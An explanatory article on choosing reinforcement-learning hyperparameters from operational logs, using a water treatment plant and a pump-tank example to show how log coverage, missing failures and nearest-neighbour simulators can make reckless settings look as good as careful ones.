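# How data-collection policies make learned simulators misrank hyperparameters in reinforcement learning

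## The task: choosing an agent's settings from logs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to try bad ones as well as good ones to find out. Researchers mostly develop these methods on games and simulated robots, where a bad action wastes only computing time. Engineers who want to use them on real machinery often have no simulator, but they usually have a log, a fixed record of how the machinery behaved while a person or another program controlled it. An engineer can use that log to choose the settings with which a new agent will start learning. The choice can go wrong, and whether it does depends a good deal on who or what controlled the machinery when the log was made.

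### A water plant with logs and no simulator

Consider a plant that treats drinking water. Once a minute, say, a controller reads the sensors (tank levels, water temperature, cloudiness, pressure across a filter membrane) and adjusts the pumps and the chemical doses. The sensor readings make up the *state* $S_t$ and the adjustment is the *action* $A_t$. A number that the engineer computes after each adjustment, perhaps a bonus for clean water minus the energy used, is the *reward* $R_{t+1}$. The plant then moves to its next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for a policy with a high *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards:

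$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts; at 1, all future rewards count equally. Some tasks are divided into episodes, each ending in success or failure before a new one starts. Others, such as operating a water plant, continue without episodes.

Human operators have run this plant so far, perhaps with help from a simple automatic controller. Their way of choosing actions is the *behaviour policy*, and the log consists of the transitions it produced, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The log therefore contains outcomes only for doses the operators chose, and another year of logging will not change that if they keep to their habits.

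The example resembles a real case. Sakhadeo (2021), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, traces the question to a project to run a water treatment plant with reinforcement learning. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, worked with more than two years of logs from a plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. The logs covered 480 sensor channels, with one reading a second, and there was no simulator of the plant.

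### What the settings do

Before the agent learns anything, someone has to fix the values that govern how it learns. These are its hyperparameters, and one full choice of them is a hyperparameter setting. The step size $\alpha$ is the most familiar. In one of the simplest learning rules, the agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the return from each state and corrects it after every step:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

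The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the new one based on the latest step, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gap that the agent closes. If $\alpha$ is tiny, the agent may need months to learn that a dose is wasteful. If $\alpha$ is large, one odd sensor reading can change the estimates sharply.

Exploration has a hyperparameter too. A common scheme picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $q(s,a)$ is the estimated return after that action and $\tau$ is the temperature. A high $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, while a low $\tau$ makes the agent almost always take the action with the highest estimate. At a water plant, $\tau$ strongly affects how often the agent tries an unusual dose.

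Widely used agents have dozens of hyperparameters. Coblin (2024), in *Calibration Models for Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warns that a badly tuned agent could dump large amounts of chemicals into the water. Testing settings on the plant itself would also be slow. At one decision a minute, a run of 30,000 steps takes about three weeks, and trying twenty settings once each would take more than a year.

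The largest body of evidence on how much the choice of settings matters comes from a neighbouring problem. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour, ranging from simulated robots to Atari games. On 49 of the datasets, they could compare tuned runs with runs that used the original authors' code and recommended settings. The algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ in the untuned runs but above it in the tuned ones, though the two sets of runs also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. Results varied more across settings than across random seeds, which reflect luck, in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% once they removed outlying settings.

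Among the best quarter of settings, though, the spread shrank to about the size of the variation due to luck. This suggests that an engineer gains most by avoiding bad settings and little by finding the best one. It does not help much in guessing which settings are bad, because most algorithms were sensitive to between one and three hyperparameters, often different ones on different datasets. Omi and colleagues did derive default settings that transfer well across their datasets, and these may work on a new task that resembles one of them. But they could score every policy by running it for 100 episodes in its intended environment, which the water engineer cannot do.

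### The selection problem

Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, studied the engineer's version of the problem, which they named Data2Online. The inputs are a log $\mathcal{D}$ and a set $\Lambda$ of candidate settings. A candidate $\lambda$ might combine a step size, a number of neural-network layers and a set of starting weights for the network. Write $\text{Perf}(\lambda)$ for the performance of an agent that starts learning in the deployment environment, here the real plant, with setting $\lambda$ and goes on for $T$ steps. For a plant that runs without a break this is the total reward; for a task in episodes it is the average return per episode. The task is to output a setting $\tilde\lambda$ such that

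$$\text{Perf}(\tilde\lambda) \ge \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\text{Perf}(\lambda) - \varepsilon$$

The *selection regret* is how far the chosen candidate's score falls below the best candidate's, and the condition requires it to be at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose three step sizes would score 900, 890 and 400 on the plant, and the engineer can tolerate a loss of 20. Then either of the first two is an acceptable choice, but the third is not.

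$\text{Perf}$ counts from the first step, so it includes the agent's performance before it has learned much.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, uses the term "offline algorithm selection" for the slightly wider task of ranking whole learning algorithms by their expected online performance.

### The search loop

Since $\text{Perf}(\lambda)$ is unknown, Wang and colleagues use the log to build a stand-in for the plant, which they call a calibration model (unrelated to the calibration of probabilities). A calibration model takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. Theirs does this by looking up similar moments in the log. The search then runs as follows.

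1. Learn the calibration model from the log.
2. Create a fresh agent with one of the candidate settings and put it in a start state drawn at random from those in the log.
3. Let it act and learn. The agent picks an action, the model returns the next state and the reward, and the agent updates its policy just as it would on the plant. At the end of an episode, record the return and move the agent to a new start state. It keeps what it has learned.
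4. Stop after a fixed number of steps and average the recorded returns. Repeat with new agents for several runs and average again. The result is the score of that setting.
5. Do the same for every candidate and choose the one with the highest score.

In the version for episodic tasks, an episode may last at most one thirtieth of the total steps, so that every agent gets at least 30 attempts. With 15,000 total steps, for example, the limit is 500 steps.

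The engineer takes only the chosen setting to the plant and discards the policies that agents learned inside the model. A new agent then starts on the real pumps, from scratch unless the setting includes starting weights. If the engineer cares only about the final policy, the loop can score its performance instead of the average during learning. The loop can also train several models, each on the log minus a random tenth, and judge each setting by its worst result across those models. Extra runs on a single model average out luck, but they don't remove the model's errors, which are the same in every run.

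Coblin and colleagues' formulation shows another difficulty. Let $\mathscr{A}$ be the learning algorithm, $p$ the true dynamics of the plant and $\hat p$ the calibration model. On the plant, setting $\lambda$ produces a sequence of policies $\mathscr{A}(\lambda; p)$, one for each step of learning. In the model it produces $\mathscr{A}(\lambda; \hat p)$, generally a different sequence. An error in $\hat p$ therefore affects the score both by changing the rewards the agent collects and by changing what it learns from them, and so what it does next. Their stated aim is for the best setting in the model to be the best on the plant as well, which is stricter than the $\varepsilon$ condition. Both conditions allow scores that are wrong in absolute terms, as long as a good setting still ranks first.

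The length of the simulation is another problem. Coblin points out that planning methods typically run learned models for 10 to 100 steps at a time, whereas evaluating one setting takes thousands or even millions. Even a long simulation covers only the early part of an agent's deployment, so Wang and colleagues expect the approach to work best for hyperparameters whose influence fades, such as an initial step size that the agent later adapts.

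Industry is probably doing this already, according to the published abstract, but no one had systematically studied when it works.

### Choosing a learner and choosing a fixed policy

Offline reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of log, but it learns a policy from the data and deploys it with no further learning. Different hyperparameters yield different policies, so someone still has to decide which to deploy. However, each candidate is a fixed policy, which always responds to a given state with the same action probabilities. A large literature covers how to estimate the return of such a policy from a log. The JumpStart policies are of this kind.

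In Data2Online, the candidate is a learning agent. Its behavior at step 10,000 depends on everything that happened to it in the previous 9,999 steps, so an evaluator has to reproduce its whole learning history. This seems harder than evaluating a fixed policy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The standard theory covered fixed policies, so they had to extend it.

They nevertheless expected the problem to be easier overall. Picking one of three step sizes is a much smaller decision than picking one of all possible policies. A learner that keeps collecting data can also recover from a poor start. An offline learner cannot, because, as the general overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it cannot explore the consequences of its own actions. Sakhadeo adds an argument about coverage, meaning how many of the states and actions the new agent will meet appear in the log. If the log misses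 part of the plant's range, a policy learned from it will be useless there. When the log is used only to choose settings, the agent has practised on a slightly different plant, and the settings may well carry over if the inputs, the size of the rewards and the dynamics are similar enough.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues lend this some support. They used logs of 5,000 transitions from two small benchmark tasks, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Puddle World (reaching a goal while avoiding puddles). Settings chosen using the nearest-neighbour model were as good as those found by searching in the real task. A fixed policy learned from the same logs generally did worse than an agent learning online with randomly chosen settings. This mostly shows the value of continued learning, because the online agents got thousands of steps of real experience that the fixed policy did not.

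A second experiment seems to me-free of that ambiguity only in part, but it is more telling.

After collecting the Acrobot log, Wang and colleagues doubled the length and mass of the pendulum's first link. An agent that learned afresh on the changed pendulum, with settings chosen in the old calibration model, beat all three fixed policies they tried. The online learner again had the advantage of real experience. This time one of the fixed policies came from the calibration model, and it did worst, so the same kind of model was usable for choosing settings but a poor source of policies.

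### Why the early mistakes matter

A new agent at the water plant starts untrained. In its first hours it will try doses that no operator would consider, and $\text{Perf}$ includes the resulting damage. A setting is good partly because it keeps such mistakes few and lets the agent learn from them quickly. To score this, the calibration model has to reproduce the damage the mistakes cause, which it can learn only from the log.

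The argument for tolerating poor coverage assumes that the model's rewards and dynamics are similar enough to the plant's, but this assumption can fail. If the operators never overdosed the water, the log contains no overdoses or penalties for them, and a model that only replays logged outcomes cannot produce either. A reckless setting may then score as well as a careful one. Wang and colleagues saw this in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, where a skilled controller's log produced a model in which the pole never fell and most settings looked excellent.

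*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* warns that gaps in the log may also have the opposite effect, leading the selection to favour overly conservative algorithms, for instance because the model predicts a disastrous outcome for every unfamiliar action.

The Drayton Valley study cannot show how serious this is on a real plant. Its agent predicts sensor readings but takes no actions, so its early errors never push the plant into states the operators had avoided.

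## Auditing the log: which states, actions and failures it contains

Before building a simulator, an engineer can inspect the log to find out what the operators avoided. The engineer needs to check how well the log covers what the new agent will encounter while learning.

The number of rows in a log is a poor guide to its coverage. Coblin mentions a water plant that yields about 86,000 samples a day. If the tank stays half full all day, those samples are near-copies of one situation. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared logs from five kinds of controller on six small simulated tasks. All the logs for a given task had the same number of steps, but the expert controllers' logs contained fewer distinct state-action pairs, on average, than the random controllers' logs.

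On a real plant, that count depends on how the engineer groups sensor readings into bins, for example by rounding tank level to the nearest ten percent. Binning is necessary because hundreds of sensors report decimals, which makes nearly every row distinct. The count also gives pairs that the new agent will never visit the same weight as pairs it will visit.

### Comparing the agent's visits with the log's

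A better measure compares two sets of frequencies. Let $d^b(s,a)$ be the fraction of logged steps with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the fraction of its steps that a policy $\pi$ would spend there on the real plant. The *density ratio* is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

Suppose a policy would spend 2% of its steps running a pump fast into a nearly full tank, but only 0.1% of the log's rows record this situation. Each of those rows then has to represent 20 times its share of the log.

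The largest value of the ratio is the *concentrability coefficient*. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, whose visits are $d^\star$:

$$C^\star = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

The coefficient cannot fall below 1, because both sets of fractions add up to one. When it is near 1, the log resembles the optimal policy's behaviour, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that imitating the log may then be enough. The coefficient is infinite if the optimal policy ever does something absent from the log.

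A finite $C^\star$ means the log covers a single good policy. All-policy coverage is much more demanding because it requires a bound on the ratio for every policy at once. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, illustrates the difficulty with the game of Go, where almost every pair of position and move is reachable under some policy.

According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), algorithms typically need all-policy coverage when they have no protection against overestimation. The plain search loop has none, so a model error that makes a single bad setting look excellent is enough to make it choose badly.

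### Why the poor policies count too

An offline learner can often manage with coverage of one good policy, because it can stay close to that policy and avoid everything else. An agent that learns on the plant has no such option, because $\text{Perf}(\lambda)$ counts every policy it passes through, from the nearly random first one onwards. Over $T$ steps, its visits average out to

$$d_\lambda(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a \mid \lambda)$$

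The log has to cover this distribution, and it has to do so for the bad candidates as well as the good ones.

Two step sizes may lead to the same good policy within 15,000 steps, even though the agent behaves almost randomly for the first 500 steps with one and the first 5,000 with the other. The near-random stage then takes up 3% of the steps in one case and 33% in the other, and it accounts for most of the difference in performance. An expert's log may cover the final policy perfectly and still give the engineer no basis for preferring either step size.

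Wang and colleagues proved a bound on the error in a simulated learner's score, but they had to assume that the model is nearly right for every state and action. To support that assumption, a log must cover nearly every state and action, unless the engineer knows enough about the plant to fill the gaps. Ranking hyperparameters correctly may require less coverage than scoring them correctly.

### What different controllers leave behind

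A controller that acts at random tries every action, but only in the states it can reach, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes. Random pump speeds will soon flood a tank or run it dry, so the log will have many failures and no long period of steady operation. Such logs are uncommon in practice because of the failures involved in collecting them.

Random data can work better where bad choices do not end a run early. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that an algorithm learned effective factory scheduling from random solutions, in a setting where even poor choices lead to a complete schedule in the same number of steps. However, the random logs had fewer examples close to each state-action pair than logs that combined two better sources of schedules, which contained only about half as many distinct pairs.

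A log collected by an expert contains long successful stretches and few failures. If the expert follows a fixed rule, the log also contains only one action for each state, so it doesn't show what other actions would have done there. A simulator trained on such data may predict success for actions that fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) fine-tuned learned simulators of a robot arm and tested them on actions that fail in reality. When the simulators were fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, 90% of their predictions for those actions looked like successes. The figure fell to 33% when the fine-tuning data also included failures, made by altering the actions in successful demonstrations.

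*Prophet*, the robot simulator in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), produced realistic missed grasps and other failures even though it was fine-tuned only on successes. But it could draw on earlier training, which a plant simulator built from one log can't do.

A mediocre controller fails more often, which helps, but it may keep failing in the same way. One that reacts too slowly to rising inflow will flood the tank repeatedly and perhaps never run it dry. The extra failures may also be too few. In Cartpole, a log from a controller that failed twice as often as the skilled one still led to poor hyperparameter choices.

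The source of the failures in a log matters as well as their number. In another comparison, *World Models Dream of Success* held the number of failures per task equal and varied only their source. With failures from altered demonstrations, the gap between the simulator's values for success and failure was 0.124. With failures that the robot's own policy had just produced, the gap was only 0.014.

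The most promising log is probably one recorded while the controller was still learning, since it contains early mistakes, later competence and much in between. In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the complete training histories of learning agents had a good balance of distinct state-action pairs and high returns. Such logs are also valuable because, according to the robotics paper *WorldGuide* (2026), partly trained controllers fail at critical moments, such as letting go of an object too early, and these failures lie close to the boundary between success and failure.

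### How coverage shrinks as a controller improves

The rate at which learning controllers explore changes over time, however. This is easiest to see in a *bandit*, a task with no changing state in which the controller repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) analyses a version in which the bonus after $n$ tries of an option is $\sqrt{2\log M}/\sqrt{n}$, where $M$ is the length of the log. The bonus shrinks with more tries, so the algorithm settles on the option that seems best.

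If the average rewards of two options differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, the formula gives roughly 60 tries of the worse option in a log of 10,000 choices and roughly 110 in a log of a million. The worse option's share of the log falls from about 0.6% to about 0.01%.

Zhang and Sinclair measure coverage with a quantity $\tau$, which in a bandit is roughly the share of the log that goes to the least-tried option. They prove that if the largest gap between the best option and any other is at most of order $M^{-p}$, with $p$ between 0 and ½, then $\tau$ is at least of order $M^{2p-1}$. When the options are nearly equal, the algorithm needs many tries to tell them apart, so the log covers them better. This is a guaranteed minimum under particular conditions, and they did not measure a decline in coverage in any real log. A bandit also has no dangerous states, which an improving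 controller on a plant would stop visiting.

In the example, though, the number of times the worse option was tried rose even as its share of tries fell sharply. An engineer with a log from a learning controller should therefore keep the oldest part. Trimming the log to the most recent year, perhaps because the controller performed badly before then, may discard nearly all the useful mistakes.

### Effective sample size and the proposed cut-offs

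The density ratio can also serve to estimate how many of the rows are really useful. If logged row $i$ has ratio $w_i$, the *effective sample size* is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If every row has the same ratio, the effective sample size equals the number of rows. Suppose instead that an agent would spend half its time in situations that make up 1% of a 10,000-row log, and the other half in situations that make up the remaining 99%. Then 100 rows have a ratio of 50, the rest have a ratio of about 0.5, and the effective sample size is just under 400.

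*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results that hold with a stated probability, proposes three tests that a log should pass before anyone deploys a policy learned from it. The effective sample size should be at least 200 at every stage of an episode. The 99th percentile of the density ratios should be at most 30, so that a few rows do not dominate the estimate. The 95th percentile of the *leverage scores* should be at most 0.5. A score near 1 means that an estimate depends almost entirely on one row, because few others resemble it.

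The exact numbers have little support. Steier calls them practical defaults, not sharp theoretical limits, and lists rigorous error bounds for such diagnostics as an open problem. In the survey's worked example, on a ten-by-ten grid, a log of 5,000 random episodes has an effective sample size of 74 and fails all three tests. Adding 200 targeted episodes raises the effective sample size to 312, and the log then passes. The survey introduces no new data or code, so the example looks like an illustration rather than an experimental result.

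A more serious weakness for choosing hyperparameters is that the tests assign ratios only to logged rows. If an agent behaves exactly like the old controller 90% of the time and spends the other 10% in states absent from the log, every logged row has the same ratio, 0.9, and the effective sample size is 10,000 out of 10,000.

The ratios also require knowing which states the agent would visit, which Steier estimates by running the policy in a learned model. If that model only replays logged states, the estimate leaves out any state missing from the log. Steier's tests also apply to one fixed policy, so an engineer would have to repeat them for early, middle and late versions of each candidate agent. A failed test is a useful warning, but I would not take a pass as evidence that the log is adequate.

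### An audit, worked on a pump log

Plain counting catches some of what these tests miss. Suppose a pump fills a storage tank, and once a minute a controller sets it to off, slow or fast. The log has 10,000 steps in 50 runs of 200 steps each, and the tank never overflowed. (All the figures are invented.)

The log has 50 runs of 200 steps each, none with an overflow. Steps within a run resemble each other, so the evidence about a rare event comes from the number of independent runs. If the chance of an overflow in one run is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 0.058$, so the 95% upper limit is about 6% per run. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs, which gives $3/50$, or 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without an overflow. Dividing 3 by all 10,000 steps gives 0.03%, but that is the limit per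 step, and over 200 steps it again comes to about 6%.

The calculation fails if the runs are not independent. Say they took place on five days, ten runs a day, and whether the tank overflows depends entirely on the day's weather. Then there are only five independent observations, and the limit is about 45%.

The next step is to count each kind of failure separately. If the tank ran dry in four of the 50 runs, recording only "four failures" would leave out that none was an overflow. Simulators can go wrong in the same way. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a test of learned robot simulators, found that some tracked success rates well but misrepresented which failures occurred, or when.

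Then tabulate the actions near the danger limits. For overflow, that means the upper part of the tank:

| Tank level | Pump off | Pump slow | Pump fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 400 | 3,100 | 4,700 |
| 70–90% | 900 | 700 | 50 |
| Above 90% | 146 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the 6% limit holds only for the old controller, which almost always switched the pump off when the tank was nearly full. A new agent that explores will sometimes choose fast in that state. The log contains no such step, so the density ratio is infinite, and the lack of overflows in the log is no evidence of what would happen if the agent did. The log has four steps with the pump on slow and the tank nearly full, or 0.04% of the total. If the new agent spends 1% of its early steps running the pump on slow in that state, the ratio is 25.

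An audit should also check for long successful stretches, because a model needs examples of good control in its training data if it is to be used to identify a good setting. In 46 of the runs, the level stayed within limits for all 200 steps, a little over three hours. That is much better than a random controller would manage, but still short if the new agent is to run for weeks, because a slow drift that takes two days to fill the tank would not appear in any run.

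The last step is to ask the operators whether they stepped in before failures. If their shift notes show that they closed the inlet valve by hand in nine of the 50 runs because the tank was getting too full, the lack of overflows in the log is due to both the controller and the operators. Without the operators, up to nine runs (18%) might have ended in an overflow.

The interventions can also corrupt the data. If the log doesn't record the valve position, the four rows with the pump on slow and the tank above 90% full may come from moments when an operator had just closed the valve. The level fell in all four, so a model built from them will predict that slow pumping lowers the level of a nearly full tank. Steier recommends recording such variables in future. For the existing log, the engineer can add the valve position from the shift notes or drop the four rows. If the rows are dropped,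 the only remaining examples above 90% are of switching the pump off.

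## Building the simulator and deciding what it does where the log is silent

After the audit, the engineer has to turn the log into a program that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a next state. The engineer can get most of these outputs from the log's rows. The hard cases are the ones the audit found with no rows, such as running the pump fast into a nearly full tank. An untrained agent will eventually try this, so the program has to return something for it.

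### Why small errors compound

Scoring one setting may take 15,000 or 30,000 steps in the model, and the model bases each prediction on the state it predicted before. Suppose a model overestimates the rise in the tank's level by 0.1 percentage points a minute. This is excellent for a one-minute forecast, but if the errors all point the same way, the simulated level is 100 points too high after 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, but they can still carry the model into a state unlike any in the log, where it has little relevant data and its next errors are likely to be larger.

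The bound that Wang and colleagues proved shows how fast the damage can grow. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Assume also that, for every state and action, the model's reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and its next-state probabilities by at most $\varepsilon_p$, summed over all next states. Then a learner's expected total reward over $T$ steps in the model differs from its expected total on the plant by at most

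$$\varepsilon_r T + \frac{\varepsilon_p\, r_{\max} T^2}{2}$$

The first term covers one reward error at each step. The second grows with the square of $T$ because a wrong transition at any step can affect all the steps that remain, which is about $T/2$ on average.

With $T = 15{,}000$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and no reward errors, the total reward is at most 15,000. If $\varepsilon_p$ is 0.001, the bound is 112,500, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a score within 1,500 points of the truth, $\varepsilon_p$ would have to be about 0.000013 or less. This is a worst case, and real models may do far better. The theorem also does not cover tasks whose episodes vary in length, such as Acrobot and Puddle World. Wang and colleagues describe it as a sanity check.

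They looked for a model that keeps producing plausible states however long it runs, rather than one with that level of accuracy, and named two properties that help. A *stable* model remains in a certain region of states if it starts there. A *self-correcting* model may produce a few unreal states but then returns to real ones.

### The nearest-neighbour model

Their own model never invents a state. It consists of the log and a way of measuring the distance between states, and it works like this:

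1. Draw a start state at random from those in the log and give it to the agent.
2. Let the agent choose an action. Among the rows with that action, find the three whose states are closest to the current one. If actions are continuous, like a chemical dose, measure the distance between whole state-action pairs instead.
3. If even the closest row is further away than a fixed threshold, end the episode and give the agent a default return.
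4. Otherwise, pick one of the three rows at random, favouring the closer ones.
5. Return the reward and next state of that row, exactly as they stand in the log. Continue from that next state.

For step 4, row $i$ at distance $d_i$ gets the weight

$$1 - \frac{d_i}{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}$$

The three weights add up to 2, so the program has to halve them to get probabilities. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 7 give weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%.

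Under this formula, the closest row never gets a probability above one half, even if it matches the current state exactly. This matters when the log has few rows similar to the current state. Suppose the pump log had only one row with the pump on slow and the tank above 90%. The other two neighbours would then be rows where the tank was emptier, and with distances of 1, 100 and 100, the model would return one of their outcomes about half the time. The threshold would not prevent this, because it applies only to the closest row.

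Using a single neighbour would avoid the problem, but Sakhadeo explains that an agent that returned to the same state and repeated its actions would then see the same sequence again and could get stuck in a loop. Sakhadeo also expects the added randomness to favour settings that work under slightly different dynamics. Such settings are likely to be safer for a plant that may have changed since the logging.

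Once the program has found the neighbours of every row and stored them in a table, the method is fast because each simulated step is a single lookup. Coblin and colleagues built such a table from every tenth sample in a year of water-plant readings. The table covered 3.2 million rows of 142 numbers each and took about ten hours to build on an ordinary quad-core processor. Compared with a model built from one week of data, the model built from the full year produced more realistic sequences for water temperature but less realistic ones for cloudiness.

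### Which states count as close

Much now depends on the measure of distance. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of sensor readings, is the obvious choice, but it can be small between situations that lead to very different outcomes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but an agent may need many steps to get from one to the other, and moving right has different results on the two sides. Similarly, two moments at a water plant may differ in only one of 142 readings, the position of a valve, and what happens over the next hour may still be very different.

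Their remedy is to learn a new description $\psi(s)$ of each state, called a Laplacian representation, in which states are close if the controller passed from one to the other within a few steps. A neural network computes $\psi$, and training minimises

$$\sum_{t} \lVert \psi(s_t) - \psi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \sum_{i,j} \left[ \left(\psi(s_i)^\top \psi(s_j)\right)^2 - \lVert \psi(s_i) \rVert^2 - \lVert \psi(s_j) \rVert^2 \right]$$

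The first sum is an attracting term, which is small when consecutive states have similar descriptions. The squared product in the second sum is a repelling term, which pushes the descriptions of randomly chosen states towards right angles to each other. The network could make both of these zero by describing every state as a vector of zeros, so the last two terms favor longer vectors. In practice, the attracting term also uses pairs of states several steps apart, with nearer pairs sampled more often. The distance between two states is the squared straight-line distance between their descriptions. In the maze, points on opposite sides of the wall end up far apart, because no logged path goes directly from one to the other.

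However, the formula contains no rewards. A tank at 99% and a tank that has just overflowed may be one minute apart, so the attracting term pulls them together even though the overflow incurs a large penalty.

There is little evidence so far that the learned distance improves the choice of settings. On Acrobot and Puddle World, Sakhadeo found that plain Euclidean distance did almost as well, except on two of the 30 Acrobot logs. Neither task has walls, so the benefit could still be larger in tasks that do. At the water plant, the Laplacian model tracked membrane pressure more closely, but the Euclidean model ranked learning rates better for predicting temperature and cloudiness. Coblin and colleagues suggest this may be because they tuned the representation for the pressure sensor.

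### What a neural network does differently

A nearest-neighbour model can only reuse outcomes from the log, but a neural network that learns the dynamics from the log can also generalise to states missing from it. Sakhadeo's version uses three small networks to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. Each learns by minimising the squared error of its one-step predictions.

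Such a network may predict states that cannot exist. If the same action sometimes takes an agent left around a wall and sometimes right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which may lie inside the wall. A network that predicts probabilities for several outcomes can avoid this mistake. But it still uses its own predictions as inputs, and these can become less plausible over many steps.

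Coblin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a standard network and a GRU, a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs, on a week of the plant's sensor readings. They then ran each for 30,000 steps. The predictions tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps, which is less than two minutes at one reading a second. The nearest-neighbour models produced pressure readings that resembled the real ones over the whole run, but did less well on other sensors. They also generally ranked the learning rates of a prediction agent correctly, while the two networks did not.

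Training the standard network to predict several steps ahead did not help. Both networks had only two layers of 512 units, so larger forecasting models may do better. Some networks are guaranteed to be stable, but they need a specialised architecture.

The nearest-neighbour model avoids impossible states, but it can still make impossible moves between real ones, such as a jump through a gridworld wall.

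### Failures that no setting can cause

Returning only logged states keeps the model stable, but it also limits what can go wrong in it. Write $N(s,a)$ for the three rows that the model finds for state $s$ and action $a$, $s'_i$ for the next state in row $i$, and $p_i$ for the probability of picking that row. Unless the model ends the episode with a default return, the probability that it moves to a state $f$ is

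$$\hat P(f \mid s,a) = \sum_{i \in N(s,a)} p_i \,\mathbf{1}[s'_i = f]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Now let $f$ be an overflowing tank, and suppose that no row of the log ends in one. Every term in the sum is then zero, whatever the state and action. The agent does not start in an overflow either, because the start states also come from the log. Its chance of reaching one in 15,000 steps is therefore zero.

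This argument holds for any hyperparameters, so a reckless setting and a careful one have the same simulated rate of overflows. Their simulated rate of penalties is also the same, because the rewards come from logged rows too.

Longer simulations, more runs and a better distance measure all leave the failure count at zero. Training several models on different parts of the log doesn't help either, because leaving out rows can remove failures but can't add them. Coblin and colleagues, for example, divide their log into five consecutive blocks and build five models, each omitting one block. If all the overflows in a log happened during one stormy week, one of the five models could have none.

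With a neural network, the probability of an overflow is not automatically zero. If the network has learned that fast pumping raises the level by two points a minute, it may predict a level of 101%. But the network that predicts rewards was trained on data without overflows, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a penalty for one. If the engineer has a formula for the reward, applying it to the predicted level would produce the penalty, provided the level forecast is still accurate outside the range of the log.

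### The default return

The nearest-neighbour model's only other way to represent danger is the default return in step 3, and the threshold determines when it applies. Suppose the tank is 95% full and the agent sets the pump to fast, but the closest rows with a fast pump come from tanks between 70% and 90% full. If the threshold is loose, the model can use them and may return a row in which the level rose from 88% to 89%. The simulated tank then drops from 95% to 89% in a minute, and the agent learns that running the pump fast is a good way to lower the level. If the threshold is tight, the model rejects these rows and uses the default.

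Where the log has no data, Wang and colleagues use a default they call pessimistic: the simulator gives the lowest return in the log and ends the episode. An agent that tries an unfamiliar action therefore gets a poor result and becomes less likely to try it again.

How pessimistic the rule is depends on the worst episode in the log. Consider a task with the rewards used in the paper's Cartpole experiments, where each ordinary step earns 0 and each failure earns −1. If the log contains no failures, every return in it is 0. The lowest return is then the same as that of a perfect run, so the agent is not penalized for an action that would have caused a failure. This is an inference from the rule, and the paper's experiments did not test it.

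The problem can be worse when the agent earns rewards for good operation, because the default return, meant as a penalty, can become a bonus. Suppose the pump controller earns 1 for every minute with the level within limits and loses 1,000 for an overflow. In a log of 200-minute runs without overflows, the undiscounted returns might range from 185 to 200, so the default is 185. The published pseudocode gives the agent this default as the reward for its last step, in addition to what it has already earned. An agent that runs the tank well for 100 minutes and then tries an unlogged action would score 285, compared with 200 for a perfect run.

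This cannot happen in Acrobot or Puddle World, where the reward for every step is −1 or lower. After 100 steps in Acrobot, a default of −150 brings the total to −250, which is worse than any run in the log.

A more skilled controller probably makes the default milder in general, because its worst episode is better. If the controller also sticks to fewer actions, the agent runs into the default more often.

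### Pessimism and optimism

An engineer could replace the lowest logged return with a much worse number, such as the estimated cost of an overflow. Whether this improves the ranking depends on what the unlogged actions would do.

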